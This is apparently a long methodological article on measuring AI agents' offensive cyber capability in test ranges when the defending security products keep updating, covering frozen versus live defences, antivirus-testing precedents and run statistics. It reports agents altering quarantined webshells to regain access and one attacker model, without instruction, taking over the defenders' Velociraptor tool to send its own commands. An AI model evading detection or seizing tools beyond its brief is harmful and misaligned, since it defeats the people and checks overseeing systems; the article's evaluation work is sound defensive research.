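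The third part is a counter that restarts with each series. It fell from 301 in March to 49 in September, so a tester who looked only at it might think the September content was older. The counter also doesn't show how many updates a machine received. It rose from 339 on 17 November to 522 on 29 November, about 15 a day, which is more than the "several times a day" Microsoft usually mentions. Some numbers may never reach customers. At the same pace, the counter would have advanced by nearly 2,900 between the March and September dates.

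These numbers don't show whether Defender would treat a particular attack differently. Microsoft publishes a change log for each content version, but it gives little detail. *Change logs for security intelligence update version 1.463.522.0* (2026) lists no new detections and about 90 updated ones, including those for Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel, toolkits for simulating attacks that criminals also use. The log gives only each detection's name and severity, so readers can't tell whether the update changed how easily Defender would catch an agent that used Brute Ratel.

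The updates also change more than file signatures. Microsoft's *Change logs for security intelligence update version 1.447.159.0* (2026), from 4 April, lists updated detections whose names begin with "Behavior". A content update can therefore affect an attack that never writes a known malicious file to disk.

The version numbers also don't show cloud verdicts, exclusions, old alerts or autonomous response. The download page shows only what Microsoft was offering, and a machine on a slower update channel could have had a different version on the same day. A report that tests took place "with Defender fully updated on 4 September" is therefore better than nothing, but it can't replace readings from the machines.

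### What published evaluations report

Security researchers have long had trouble with undocumented products. *Challenges and Pitfalls in Malware Research*, by Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues, reviews 491 papers published between 2000 and 2018 and names closed-source products as one reason malware research is hard to reproduce. In recent tests involving AI agents, researchers have recorded the agents much more carefully than the defences.

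*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes eight cyber ranges with 156 machines. Four of the ranges require the agent to evade defences, and some contain antivirus software that blocks common attack files. The best attacker, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 working through the coding agent Codex, completed 31.7% of the tasks that involved moving through an internal network.

When the antivirus software removed a webshell, a small program that lets an attacker run commands through a web server, agents could alter the file and quickly regain access. Liu and colleagues conclude that simple signature-based blocking is often not enough against AI agents. This seems plausible, but the evidence is much stronger if the agents got past a current commercial product than if they got past a basic scanner with old signatures.

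The paper doesn't name the antivirus software or give its version. Its appendix is otherwise precise, listing Codex version 0.133.0, a GPT-5.5 snapshot from 23 April, the Linux kernel, the version of Docker (the software that runs the range's machines as containers) and the server's processor. The paper mentions Windows Defender only in a general description of how attacks proceed. Windows Defender was almost certainly not the product tested, since the ranges consist of containers on a Linux server.

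The most specific description of a defence is of an "audit daemon" on one range's file-sharing server, which quarantines suspicious files, monitors programs and connections, and stops malicious activity. The paper does not state whether the researchers wrote this program themselves, in which case it changes only when they change it, or whether it relies on a supplier's signatures and could drift like any other product.

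The public description of the range files, OpenCyberRange's *PostExploitBench*, doesn't name an antivirus product either. The files are available only to researchers whose applications the maintainers approve. They have a commit identifier, so a researcher with access could retrieve the same version later and might find the product inside. But the commit may not fix the antivirus signatures. If a container downloads the latest signatures when it is built, two laboratories building from the same range files six months apart would get different defences.

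In some of these ranges, an AI agent also plays a simulated defender that reacts to repeated failed logins or noisy scans. The appendix lists the models used as attackers but not the one used as the defender. Changing the defender model could affect the results as much as changing the antivirus engine, so the model's version and instructions also belong in the product-state record.

Prinos and Brush describe their product and its settings much more fully, but they give no version numbers. If they had run the status command on their seven Windows machines on 18 and 20 May, readers would know whether any local component other than the EDR sensor changed before autonomous blocks rose from 111 to 991.

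The paper's automated checks gave a warning when they found a high risk score or old alerts, but the experiment could still go ahead. The paper doesn't report the scores or warnings for individual runs, so readers can't tell whether the 20 May attack started on machines that Microsoft already considered risky. The program had access to this information, and one more table would have been enough to publish it.

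*Detailed EDR_XDR Solutions Overview* (2026) covers a test of Elastic Defend that AVLab, a Polish testing organisation, ran between March and June 2026. The product ran in detect-only mode for the first series of attack techniques and with default settings for the second, of eight attack scenarios. The report states that the test ensures repeatable and comparable results, but it gives no version for the sensor, the rules or the content.

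At its usual pace, Elastic would release about six sets of behavioural rules and three sets of malware models in three months. The report doesn't give dates for the two phases, so readers can't tell whether both used the same rules and models. Differences in results between the phases could come from the change of mode, the different attacks or an update.

"Default settings" is also an incomplete description without a version number, because Elastic changes its defaults. The version matters especially in AVLab's test, which graded how completely the product recorded each attack, because recent versions of the sensor drop or merge some records by default. A lower grade for missing events could result from a default that was different a few versions earlier.

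Two of the eight scenarios used a language model to choose the attacker's next steps, one running locally and the other through OpenAI's servers. The report doesn't name either model. Anyone repeating these scenarios would have to guess which model the attacker used and what state the defending product was in. AVLab could have resolved most of the uncertainty about the product by recording its sensor version and content date.

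### A benchmark with the alerts already generated

If the task allows it, researchers can avoid most of this record-keeping by saving the product's output instead of running the product again. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that investigate past break-ins. The researchers attacked ten cloud machines over real network connections and saved a read-only copy of each disk. Each agent receives the disk copy with the alerts, vulnerability findings and configuration checks that a security product had already generated, and must work out what happened and propose repairs.

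All 23 models in the study received the same alerts, and a model released next year can be tested on them too. Even if the supplier rewrites every signature before then, the comparison between models is unaffected. But three other language models grade the answers, so anyone adding a model later should use the same versions of the graders.

The saved alerts still affect how difficult the task is. Wang and colleagues found that agents followed up well on problems the alerts exposed, but struggled to find traces of the attack that had raised no alert. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4%, but it might have scored lower with a product that missed more of the attack, or higher with one that detected more. The score therefore describes the model's performance with the alerts of one product at one time, even though later updates don't affect the ranking of the models.

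This method can't replace a live product in an intrusion test, because the intruding agent chooses its own actions and the testers can't save the product's response to a tool that the agent hasn't written yet. The problem doesn't arise with an investigating agent, which reads about an attack that has already finished and can't create new alerts.

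## Should the defence be frozen or kept up to date during a series of tests?

Testers should freeze the defence if they want to find out whether AI agents are getting better at intrusion, because that comparison requires running every agent against the same defence. They should keep it up to date if they want to find out how today's agents would fare against the defences organisations run today.

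Suppose a spring model completes 18 steps against the May version of a detection product. In November, a new model completes 26 steps against the May version and 18 against the current one. The agents have improved by eight steps against the May version, but the product's changes have cancelled out that improvement, so an organisation that updates its software is about as exposed as it was in spring. Readers could wrongly conclude that AI progress had stalled if they saw only the result against the current version, or that every organisation was in more danger if they saw only the 26. Averaging the two results doesn't help, because the model didn't complete 22 steps against either version.

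Antivirus testers have faced the same choice since at least 2009, and they use different tests for different purposes.

### Old products against new threats

SE Labs, a London testing company, ran an extreme version of the frozen test in early 2018. Its *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018) used CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around a trained model. The testers took the version from May 2015, cut it off from the internet and exposed it to 45 malicious files that had appeared since then, from nine well-known families including WannaCry and NotPetya. The product stopped 43 of the 45 files.

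This is very similar to running an autumn AI model against a spring product, since the defence stays the same while the attacks get newer. SE Labs also reported an average "predictive advantage" of 25 months, meaning the time between the model's creation and a threat's first appearance. That average is less informative than the 43 out of 45 result because it depends heavily on which threats the testers chose. A model that stops almost everything will score roughly the average gap in the sample.

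SE Labs' *Predictive malware response testing methodology* (2018) also describes working backwards, where testers start with the latest version of a product and, if it stops a threat, try older and older versions until one fails. In the Cylance test, SE Labs repeated all the attacks on three newer models, from October 2015, June 2016 and April 2017, to check that the product hadn't lost any detections, and got similar results. Cylance sponsored the test and supplied the models, but SE Labs chose the threats and checked the models' dates.

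AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing organisation, applied the same idea to 12 products in its *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016). It froze them on 3 March 2015, kept them offline and tested them on 1,463 malicious files that appeared shortly afterwards. If a scanner missed a file, the testers ran the file to give behavioural blocking a chance to stop it. Bitdefender's product protected against 99% of the files, Microsoft's 53% and ThreatTrack's 47%. Freezing a product for an AI range could therefore weaken it only slightly or remove much of its protection, depending on the supplier.

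### A stored image that testers update

Virus Bulletin, a British security publication and testing organisation, runs the VB100 certification, which tests whether a product's file scanner detects common Windows malware without too many false alarms.

An early version of Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Methodology* included both policies in one test. In the connected part, the product had internet access and scanned malicious files from the previous ten days. The testers then disconnected it and had it scan files collected over the next ten days. Virus Bulletin (2015) published averages of this kind for dozens of products, including these four:

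| Product | Files from before the freeze | Files from after the freeze | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| G Data | 96.6% | 88.4% | 8 |
| Fortinet | 94.6% | 85.2% | 9 |
| Ikarus | 92.7% | 82.2% | 11 |
| VIPRE | 94.8% | 81.4% | 13 |

According to Virus Bulletin's *VB100 comparative review on Windows 8.1 Pro 64-bit* (2015), the daily sets averaged just under 4,000 files, so chance explains very little of these falls. But the method, as written, cut products off from both their updates and their cloud services, so the falls don't show how much the loss of each contributed.

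Virus Bulletin later dropped the frozen part as obsolete. In version 1.4 of the method, its engineers restore a saved image of the product's machine about once a quarter, install Windows updates and any new build of the product, and save a new image. They then let the product update itself before the test. Virus Bulletin kept the saved image in version 1.5. Restoring it removes anything left over from the previous test, but doesn't bring back an old version of the product as a range tester would want a May snapshot to do.

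This works for VB100 because the certification isn't comparative, as Virus Bulletin (2025) states in its plan for the 2026 tests. A product passes or fails a fixed standard, so changes to the product since last quarter don't matter. But readers of AI range results usually want to compare this quarter's model with last quarter's.

### Live updates

AV-Comparatives also runs a test in which products stay fully up to date. According to its *Real-World Protection Test Methodology*, products have unrestricted access to their cloud services, and testers reset each machine after every test case. In the *Real-World Protection Test July-October 2024* (2024), the testers installed updates every morning and gave the products time to fetch newer ones before each case. AV-Comparatives describes the result as protection "under optimal conditions".

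The testers send the same malicious web address to every product at the same time. AV-TEST, a German testing organisation, also tests all products simultaneously. This makes it fair to compare different products' scores from the same day, but not one product's scores from different dates. A range tester could copy the approach by running the old and new AI models in the same week.

| Test | State of the product | What it measures |
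|---|---|---|
| SE Labs, predictive test | Old version, offline | How well an old product stops later threats |
| AV-Comparatives, retrospective test | Frozen on one date, offline | Protection against new malware before an update arrives |
| VB100, current form | Restored, then updated | Whether the current scanner meets a minimum standard |
| AV-Comparatives, real-world test | Updated before each case, online | Current protection for a connected user |

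### The dispute over offline tests

Suppliers have long objected to tests that cut off part of their products. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), which includes suppliers and testers, adopted guidance on cloud products in May 2009. AMTSO's *Best Practices for Testing in-the-Cloud Security Products* (2016) says testers can't freeze such products because they don't control the online parts. Mark Kennedy of the security company Symantec expected a frozen test to be extremely hard to run "without biasing it one way or the other" (Prince, 2009, *Anti-virus Testing Standards Come to the Cloud*).

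Borgia, a colleague of Kennedy's, later put the objection more bluntly in *Beyond the Headlines*, comparing a scan-only test to a crash test with the airbags and shoulder belts removed and only the lap belts left. He was criticising tests that scan files without running them, but his argument also applies to a range that disconnects a product from its supplier's servers. Harley (2017), who worked for the supplier ESET, agrees in *The (testing) world turned upside down* that a test of one or two layers can't be wholly accurate, though he admits that testing whole products is difficult and expensive.

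AV-Comparatives called the complaint about missing cloud access a "marketing excuse". It argued that cloud services mostly recognise known malware, so they would usually be unable to judge a new file. With cloud access, suppliers would also have had time to add most of the test files to their cloud services before the test ended, and the results would no longer have shown how products handle unknown threats. It added that many companies disable the cloud connection anyway.

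SE Labs defended its frozen test on narrower grounds. It had disconnected the machines to show that Cylance wasn't improving its product through online updates during the test. *The best security tests keep it real* called the Cylance test "a special case" and advised readers to check that ordinary tests use a live connection and let products update. This distinction between the two kinds of test seems right to me, and suppliers had good reason to object when readers treated a frozen score as a measure of current protection.

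Suppliers' opinions also tend to match how their products work. Symantec relied partly on an online reputation service, whereas Cylance advertised a product that needed few updates. A post on the blog of BlackBerry (2017), Cylance's later owner, explains how customers can test out-of-date products offline, the kind of test Symantec disliked.

More recent figures show that some products depend on the cloud much more than others. For its *Malware Protection Test* (2026), AV-Comparatives scanned the same 10,000 malicious files with and without an internet connection. The average detection rate was 91.2% offline and 96.8% online. ESET's rate barely changed, from 96.4% to 96.7%, but Microsoft's rose from 89.2% to 98.1% and Panda's from 56.1% to 88.2%. Microsoft's scanner therefore missed nearly six times as many files offline. These figures cover scanning only, and average protection rose to 99.79%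 when the testers ran the undetected files with cloud access.

An offline range can still be realistic for some organisations. In January 2026, AV-Comparatives certified products for industrial sites with no outside connection, and Elastic (2026) also offers its product for such sites. But Elastic's customers at these sites can distribute new detection content over their internal networks, so offline sites don't have to run six-month-old rules.

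### The case against freezing

A frozen defence becomes less like the ones organisations use. The four VB100 products lost 8 to 13 points within ten days, but file scans are a weak guide to how well a defence handles intrusions. Changes in behavioural detection probably matter more there.

Some of those changes now take place entirely on suppliers' servers. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes an AI agent that continuously investigates incidents across Microsoft Defender. It forms hypotheses about what an attacker may have done, looks for evidence for and against them, and creates new alerts when it finds activity that existing alerts missed. Microsoft has deployed it for tens of thousands of customers. A frozen, isolated copy of Defender would lack this agent, so an intruder could go unnoticed in the range but set off an alert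 in an ordinary company.

Testers can avoid suppliers' updates by writing the defence themselves, but the result may be even less realistic. *ZERO-APT* (2026) describes an AI intrusion test in which the "routine enterprise" defence consists of four signature rules and a language model that reads the logs. No supplier can change the four rules, but a commercial product has far more rules.

Freezing a defence doesn't make it behave identically every time. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a language model chooses whether to block traffic, stop a program, change passwords, isolate a machine or set up a decoy. Its choices vary by chance, so two runs against an unchanged defender can go differently. Freezing keeps the probabilities constant, but testers still need repeated runs to estimate them.

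A frozen engine also keeps flaws that its supplier has since fixed. Suppose a supplier fixes a bug in August and publishes a description of it. The training data of a model trained in September may include that description, but the spring model's could not. If the September model uses the bug to get past the frozen May engine, its score will rise, but it will have gained an advantage only over organisations that haven't updated. This is inferred from how engines and training work, and no published range result seems to show an agent doing it.

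A similar argument applies to public detection rules such as Sigma's and Elastic's, which include exceptions that an attacker can read to learn which activity won't raise an alert. A model trained after May may have seen the exact rules in a range frozen in May, and so score better without being any better at avoiding unfamiliar rules. There seems to be no direct evidence of how much this helps. The nearest support is AV-Comparatives' remark that keeping parts of a product in the cloud stops malware authors from adapting quickly to new rules, but that remark is about people rather than language models.

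Updating the rules would only partly solve this problem, because many of the public rules that Long and Evans traced had never had their detection logic changed. Real attackers can read public rules too, so some of the advantage is genuine. Testers could measure the advantage by writing a private set of rules of similar difficulty. If a new model beats the old one by six steps against the public set and by two against the private set, familiarity with the public rules is a likely reason for the difference.

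### The case against updating

If the defence is updated during a series of tests, product drift affects every comparison between AI models. AV-Comparatives' results show how quickly this becomes a problem. The table compares its March 2026 test with its *Malware Protection Test* (2025) from the previous September.

| Result | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, offline detection | 88.4% | 89.2% |
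| Microsoft, online protection | 100% | 99.93% |
| Microsoft, false alarms | 27 | 3 |
| Average of all products, offline detection | 93.1% | 91.2% |
| Average of all products, online protection | 99.92% | 99.79% |

The products had six months of updates between the tests, but the malicious files were also different. In 2026, AV-Comparatives began removing some files that every product detected, which made the set harder. The list of products changed slightly as well. Microsoft may have made Defender less prone to false alarms, or the harmless files may have been easier to recognise. An AI range has the same problem if the product is updated and the AI model is replaced between tests, because either change could affect the results.

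AMTSO suggests running many test cases over a long period so that unusual cases average out. This is reasonable for antivirus tests with thousands of files, but an AI range may have only a dozen runs per model, and adding more wouldn't remove product drift.

AMTSO warns that products tested later have an advantage, since their suppliers have had more time to add protection against the same threats. In an AI range, the same effect would put a model tested later at a disadvantage if it used similar tools to the earlier one.

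Suppliers may also change their products because of the test itself. Virus Bulletin gives suppliers a list of the malicious files their products missed and provides the files on request. AV-Comparatives found in 2015 that suppliers added detections for missed files, some much faster than others. In its *Anti-Tampering Certification* (2025), it told the suppliers that failed how the testers had got past their products, so that the suppliers could fix the products. Elastic says it quickly reviews false alarms from tests and adjusts its rules.

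Most of this is good for customers. If an AI agent finds a way to steal passwords unnoticed and the supplier writes a general rule against it, every customer is safer and the agent's lower score in the next test is deserved. But a supplier could write a signature for the particular program the agent used, which would improve the supplier's test result and protect almost nobody. Harley describes an older example, in which companies detected files they knew to be harmless because the files were in well-known test collections and missing them could have lowered their scores. There seems to be no published case of a supplier doing this for an AI range.

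Virus Bulletin's rules include a partial remedy. If solving a technical problem means showing the supplier the test files, Virus Bulletin may postpone the test until it has new ones. Range testers can't replace an entire network as easily, but they can withhold the agents' tools and full logs until the series is over. They should also switch off automatic sample submission, although this would make the product slightly less realistic.

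Keeping the defence up to date also exposes a test to any update or cloud service faults that day. Under version 1.5 of the VB100 method, a faulty signature update or cloud outage that affects users widely is not a reason to cancel a test. That is fair to customers, who experienced the same fault. In a comparison between AI models, though, one model could face a working product and the other a broken one.

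### Freezing within a series and refreshing on a schedule

Testers can combine the two policies by freezing the product for a series of tests and replacing it on a set date. For example, they could freeze the product on 1 May and run every model released before November against it. On 1 November, they would build a second copy of the range with the current product and run the latest models against both copies within the same two weeks. The November product would then become the frozen defence for the next series.

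Testing against both copies answers the two questions separately. The latest model's result against the May product can be compared with every other result since May, and its result against the November product shows how it performs against a current defence. Testers also learn how much the product's changes affected each model they ran on both copies. They should run at least two models, because a new rule against noisy password theft might reduce a clumsy agent's result by ten steps without affecting a careful agent's.

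This policy has partial precedents. VB100 once had a connected part and a frozen part, and SE Labs ran the same attacks against four versions of one product. But VB100 used different files in the two parts, and SE Labs tested a product designed to work offline. Neither shows that the method works for a whole network with a connected product.

The cost of the extra runs is modest. Based on the median figures for Zero Energy, ten runs of GPT-6.2 Astra against each copy would cost about $3,400 and take 308 hours of running time. Testers could finish sooner by running several copies of the range in parallel. Adding GPT-6 Astra would bring the total cost to about $12,000, which is probably still less than the cost of building and maintaining a second range.

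Choosing how often to refresh the defence is harder. VB100 updates its images about every three months, and its early version did so about every six. A three-month series keeps the defence closer to what organisations use, but testers may have only one or two new models to compare before the defence changes. Six months seems a better starting point while laboratories release models every few months. Testers should refresh early if the supplier fixes a serious flaw that an agent could use, and run the same side-by-side tests when they do.

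They should also save the new version before publishing the results of the old series. Otherwise the supplier could use those results to adjust the product to the test in time for the next series.

The policy works only for components that testers can pin. If both copies of the range connect to Microsoft's servers in November, the side-by-side runs will measure the effect of the local updates but not of changes on the servers. Testers could disconnect both copies, but the defence would be less realistic. If they want to keep the cloud features, they have to rerun the older models each time they test a new one.

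## How can runs months apart be compared when the product has changed?

Testers can rerun the old model against the current product, so that it faces the same defence as the new model. The difference between the old model's two results shows how much scores have shifted since its first test. If the testers also kept a frozen copy of the old product, they can run the new model against it, which gives a crossed design where every model is tested against every version of the product.

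| | Old product | Current product |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | The original test | A rerun |
| New model | Possible only with a frozen copy | The new test |

A tester can compare the models using two results in the same column and measure product drift using two in the same row. The bottom-left result is optional, but without it the tester can't check whether the updates affected both models equally.

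AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compares the Astra models with the older GPT-5.6 Sol by running all of them on the same range, Zero Energy, instead of relying on Sol's results from an earlier range. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on shared tests. On the test made up of complete attacks, average success rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra.

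A rerun is useful only if the old model works under its original conditions: the same saved version, instructions, tools and budget. The budget is easy to overlook. AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes the capability it measures, so an old model with a bigger allowance in autumn may look as if the product had become weaker. The tasks have to stay the same too. AISI's suite of short cyber tasks has grown to 96, but for comparisons with earlier models the institute still uses a fixed set of 70, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

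### A worked example

In this invented example, testers run model A 20 times in March against an alert-only product, which detects it in 14 runs. In September, after six months of updates, they run a new model, B, 20 times, and the product detects it in 12 runs. The detection rate seems to have fallen from 70% to 60%, and a reader might conclude that B is slightly stealthier than A.

The testers then rerun A in September, and the product detects it in 18 of 20 runs, or 90%. The apparent change is the gap between the models in September plus the drift in A's own result:

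−10 = (60 − 90) + (90 − 70) = −30 + 20

Product drift between the runs raised the detection rate by 20 points. The same version of the product detects model B 30 points less often than model A, but the original comparison showed a difference of only 10 points.

With only 20 runs in each group, chance could account for much of this. A rough 95% interval for the difference between two proportions p₁ and p₂, with n runs in each group, is:

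(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

| Comparison | Difference, in points | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| B in September against A in March | −10 | −39 to +19 |
| B against A, both in September | −30 | −55 to −5 |
| A in September against A in March | +20 | −4 to +44 |

The interval for the 30-point gap barely excludes zero, and the formula makes intervals slightly too narrow for samples this small. Fisher's exact test is better suited to small samples. It gives a probability of about 6% for a gap at least this large if the two models were equally easy to detect. The testers have decent evidence that B is stealthier, but very little idea by how much.

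The 20-point drift is not distinguishable from zero. This doesn't show that the product was unchanged, because a drift of 40 points fits the data as well as no drift. The comparison between the models in September doesn't depend on the size of the drift.

The 20 points attributed to drift also include the effect of anything else that changed between March and September, such as a different safety filter on the model supplier's servers or a bug fix in the agent's software. Testers can check for this by rerunning A on a range with no detection product. If A completes as many steps there as it did in March, the model itself has probably not changed much. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* uses a related comparison to isolate the effect of its AI defenders, running the attacker on the same infrastructure with and without them.

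Suppose the testers had also kept a frozen copy of the March product, and that this copy detects B in 11 of 20 runs. The updates would then have raised B's detection rate by 5 points and A's by 20, which could happen if the supplier had written a rule for a tool that A often uses and B never does. But the interval for the 15-point difference between these two increases runs from −24 to +54, because it combines the chance errors of all four groups of runs. Testers need about twice as many runs in each group to measure such a difference as precisely as a gap between two groups.

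### How many runs are enough?

Before a series begins, testers should decide what size of change they want to be able to notice. The usual target is 80% power, which means an 80% probability of finding a statistically significant difference if the true difference is as large as assumed. For detection rates of 70% and 90%, the number of runs needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.7)² ≈ 59

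With 20 runs per group, testers have only about a 37% chance of detecting a real 20-point shift. Detecting a shift from 70% to 80% takes about 290 runs per group, which few ranges could manage.

The cost of 59 runs depends mostly on the model. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so 59 runs would cost about $5,000, $2,700 and $70 respectively. On Zero Energy, at the median cost, 59 runs would cost nearly $10,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra and about $25,000 with GPT-6 Astra.

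Testers would need about 40 runs of each version to confirm a rise in success rate from 30% to 60%, like the one between the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. Published range tests usually use far fewer. AISI runs each model ten times on The Last Ones. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, the same score as the first version of Mythos Preview. With so few runs, the difference between their success rates is uncertain by about 40 percentage points either way, so the tie is weak evidence that they are equally capable.

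Agents vary enough between runs that a single run can rank them in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues ran six agents three times each on their tasks inside internal networks. On a single attempt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro came last with 9.8% and GLM-5.1 came third with 17.1%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average over three attempts was higher, at 12.2% against 11.4%. In one of the ranges, GPT-5.5 failed to break into a vulnerable service with a ready-made tool in one run, but got into the same service in another run with a program it wrote itself. A new signature for the ready-made tool could affect the first kind of run but not the second.

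Fewer runs are enough when the outcomes are extremely one-sided. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) ran one experiment for each of the 20 combinations of five attacker profiles, two AI defenders and two networks. Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker throughout, compromised the enterprise network in all ten experiments there and the military network in none. If the network made no difference, a split this extreme would occur by chance about once in 90,000 tries. The same experiments can't show whether either defender was slightly better, because running each combination once doesn't measure how much its results vary by chance.

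GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all of its runs, so a later model can't beat its success rate, and a somewhat stricter product might not lower it. Testers comparing models at that level would learn more from the hours taken, the cost or the number of alerts than from success rates.

Testers can do fewer runs by stopping once the estimate is good enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces an open-source tool that keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where it is low. *Knowing When to Stop* reports that this removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials in an evaluation with 200 tasks, each repeated ten times. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, by Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, also argues for choosing the number of trials as results come in. The saving would probably be smaller for a cyber range. Much of it likely comes from tasks that a model nearly always passes or nearly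 always fails, whereas a range is one long task with an uncertain outcome.

Early stopping can also reintroduce drift. If model A's runs end after three days and model B's continue for three weeks, B faces a newer product on average. The testers should therefore stop both models together. They also need a stopping rule designed for repeated checks. If they check an ordinary 95% interval after every run and stop as soon as it excludes zero, they will find false differences much too often.

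### Mixing the models within a short window

The defence can change even between runs in the same month. Suppose the testers run model A 20 times in the first week of September and model B 20 times in the second, and an update between the two weeks raises detection by 20 points for both. Compared with A, B will look 20 points easier to detect than it is. If the testers instead spread both models' runs evenly over the two weeks, about half of each model's runs will come after the update. Both averages will rise by about 10 points, and the difference between them will barely change.

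It is better to group the runs in pairs, with A first in half the pairs and B first in the other half, and to shuffle the pairs. Under strict alternation (A, B, A, B), B always follows A, so if A leaves alerts behind, they will be present in every B run. With shuffled pairs, leftover alerts will still add noise, but they won't systematically favour one model.

A shorter testing window contains fewer updates. AISI fitted GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs into the four days that Constantin gives, presumably by using several copies of the range in parallel. Testers with two copies can run A and B side by side and swap which copy each uses after every run, in case staged updates reach one copy before the other. The copies should have separate accounts with the supplier, because an attack on one might otherwise trigger alerts on the other.

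Long runs need more copies. Fifty-nine runs of GPT-6 Astra, at its median of 42.6 hours, would take about 2,500 hours. To finish them within two weeks, a tester would need eight copies running day and night, not counting the second model's runs.

Testers should clear the accumulated state between runs. In a comparison between models, a high risk score or a leftover alert should stop the next run, not just produce a warning as it did for Prinos and Brush. The agent could also start from a fresh user account each time, which saves testers from releasing a contained account by hand. The fresh accounts should all have the same privileges and a similar history so that they don't add another difference between runs.

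Testers also have to wait before collecting the results. Prinos and Brush found a typical delay of 8 to 24 minutes between an attacker's action and the logged block for two of Defender's policy rules. If A's run ends at 14:00 and B's begins at 14:05, some of A's blocks may appear in B's record.

A baseline attack at the start of the series is no substitute for mixing the runs. Prinos and Brush compared each pair of defending models with one baseline. In the pair that started on 20 May, autonomous blocks fell by 686 for one model and by 688 for the other. Both falls were measured from the same unusually high baseline of 991, so they depend largely on one afternoon's result and are not independent findings. Prinos and Brush warn that one baseline may no longer be representative several attacks later. Repeating it at the start, middle and end of a series would show whether the product had changed.

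### When the old model is no longer available

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it, so a tester may be unable to rerun it months later. The tester then needs a reference attack, which is a fixed attack repeated on different dates to reveal changes in the defence.

The simplest repeatable attack is a script that runs the same commands in the same order every time. Atomic Red Team, a public collection of small attack tests, can supply the steps. Because the script is fixed, the attack varies very little between runs, and a few repeats on each date are enough to see which steps the product now treats differently. If the product flagged 10 of 30 steps in March and flags 16 in September, with the range and settings unchanged and no alerts left over from earlier runs, the product has almost certainly changed.

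Correcting model A's March result by the change in the script's result is valid only if the updates affected A and the script equally, which is doubtful. The script may use a well-known tool for which the supplier has since written a signature, while A writes its own tools. That one signature could account for all six new detections without affecting A's result.

The opposite error is more worrying, because the script may show no change when the product has become much better at catching AI agents. In eight of the ten experiments on the enterprise network, Balassone and colleagues found that the attacker took over Velociraptor, a tool the defenders used to manage their machines, and sent its own commands through it. None of the attacker profiles included instructions to do this. If a supplier added a rule against this misuse in July, an agent that relies on it would do much worse in September,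 while a script written in March would never trigger the rule.

A script also can't adapt when the product blocks one of its steps. It either fails there or continues regardless, whereas an AI agent tries something else. One new block can therefore ruin the script's result but delay the agent by only ten minutes. For these reasons, a reference attack is best used as a warning. If its result changes, a direct comparison of A in March with B in September is suspect. If its result stays the same, the comparison is somewhat safer, but the reference attack doesn't test everything the agents do.

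Testers can make the reference attack more like an agent by saving the old model's commands from March and replaying them, which at least repeats that model's tools and habits. A replay fails once a password, an address or the product's response differs from the original. Automated attack programs can adapt a little. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) used one called Lore, which chooses its steps with a mixture of trained models and fixed rules of thumb. On a network of 37 virtual machines that the testers could restore from snapshots, Lore took about two hours to reach its goals when nobody defended. The attack program also has to stay at one version, or both it and the product may change between runs.

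An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep, seems the best substitute. AISI points out that providers can't change or withdraw such a model once it is in use. A tester could include GLM-5.2 in every series from now on, with the same instructions and budget, so that the same adaptive attacker is tested against each version of the product. This wouldn't help with A's March tests, which had no GLM-5.2 runs alongside them.

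Open-weight models are also weaker, which limits what testers can learn from them. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled, so its runs would not show the effect of an update that catches attackers at step 20. The tester should also run the model on their own machines, or record which company hosted it, because hosts can set up the same model differently. DeepSeek V4-Pro would be a cheap reference attacker at $1.19 a run, though it got less far than GLM-5.2.

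### Rescoring stored logs

In an alert-only range, testers can sometimes check each model's runs against both sets of rules without running any attack again. They apply the September rules to A's saved logs from March to see which runs the new rules would have detected, and they apply the March rules to B's logs from September. As long as nobody acts on the alerts and the agents don't react to the product, the agents would have done the same things under either set of rules.

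Rescoring estimates the effect of a rule change more precisely than a rerun. Suppose the September rules detect 18 of A's 20 March runs, including all 14 that the old rules detected. The attacks are identical, so the rule change must account for all four extra detections. The rough 95% interval for the 20-point increase narrows from 48 points wide with a rerun to about 35 with rescoring, because A's choices are the same in both groups.

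This method works best with open rules. The network used by Nyberg and colleagues had 586 Sigma rules, and a tester could retrieve an older or newer version of each from the public collection. But testers also need the full stream of raw events, with exact times. On that network, the monitoring software on each machine sent an event to the central database when the event matched an existing rule. A tester who stored only those events could find out which alerts a new set of rules would drop, but not which it would add, because events that matched none of the old rules would be missing.

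Even the full stream may not be enough if the March sensor omitted or merged events that a September rule needs. Rules that detect behaviour unusual for a user also need weeks of ordinary activity from before the attack. If a rule matches nothing in the old logs, the tester should first check that the logs contain the data it needs.

Testers can also scan the agent's stored tools from March with the September engine. This tests only the part of the product that examines files. The scan should run on an isolated machine so that the tools don't reach suppliers.

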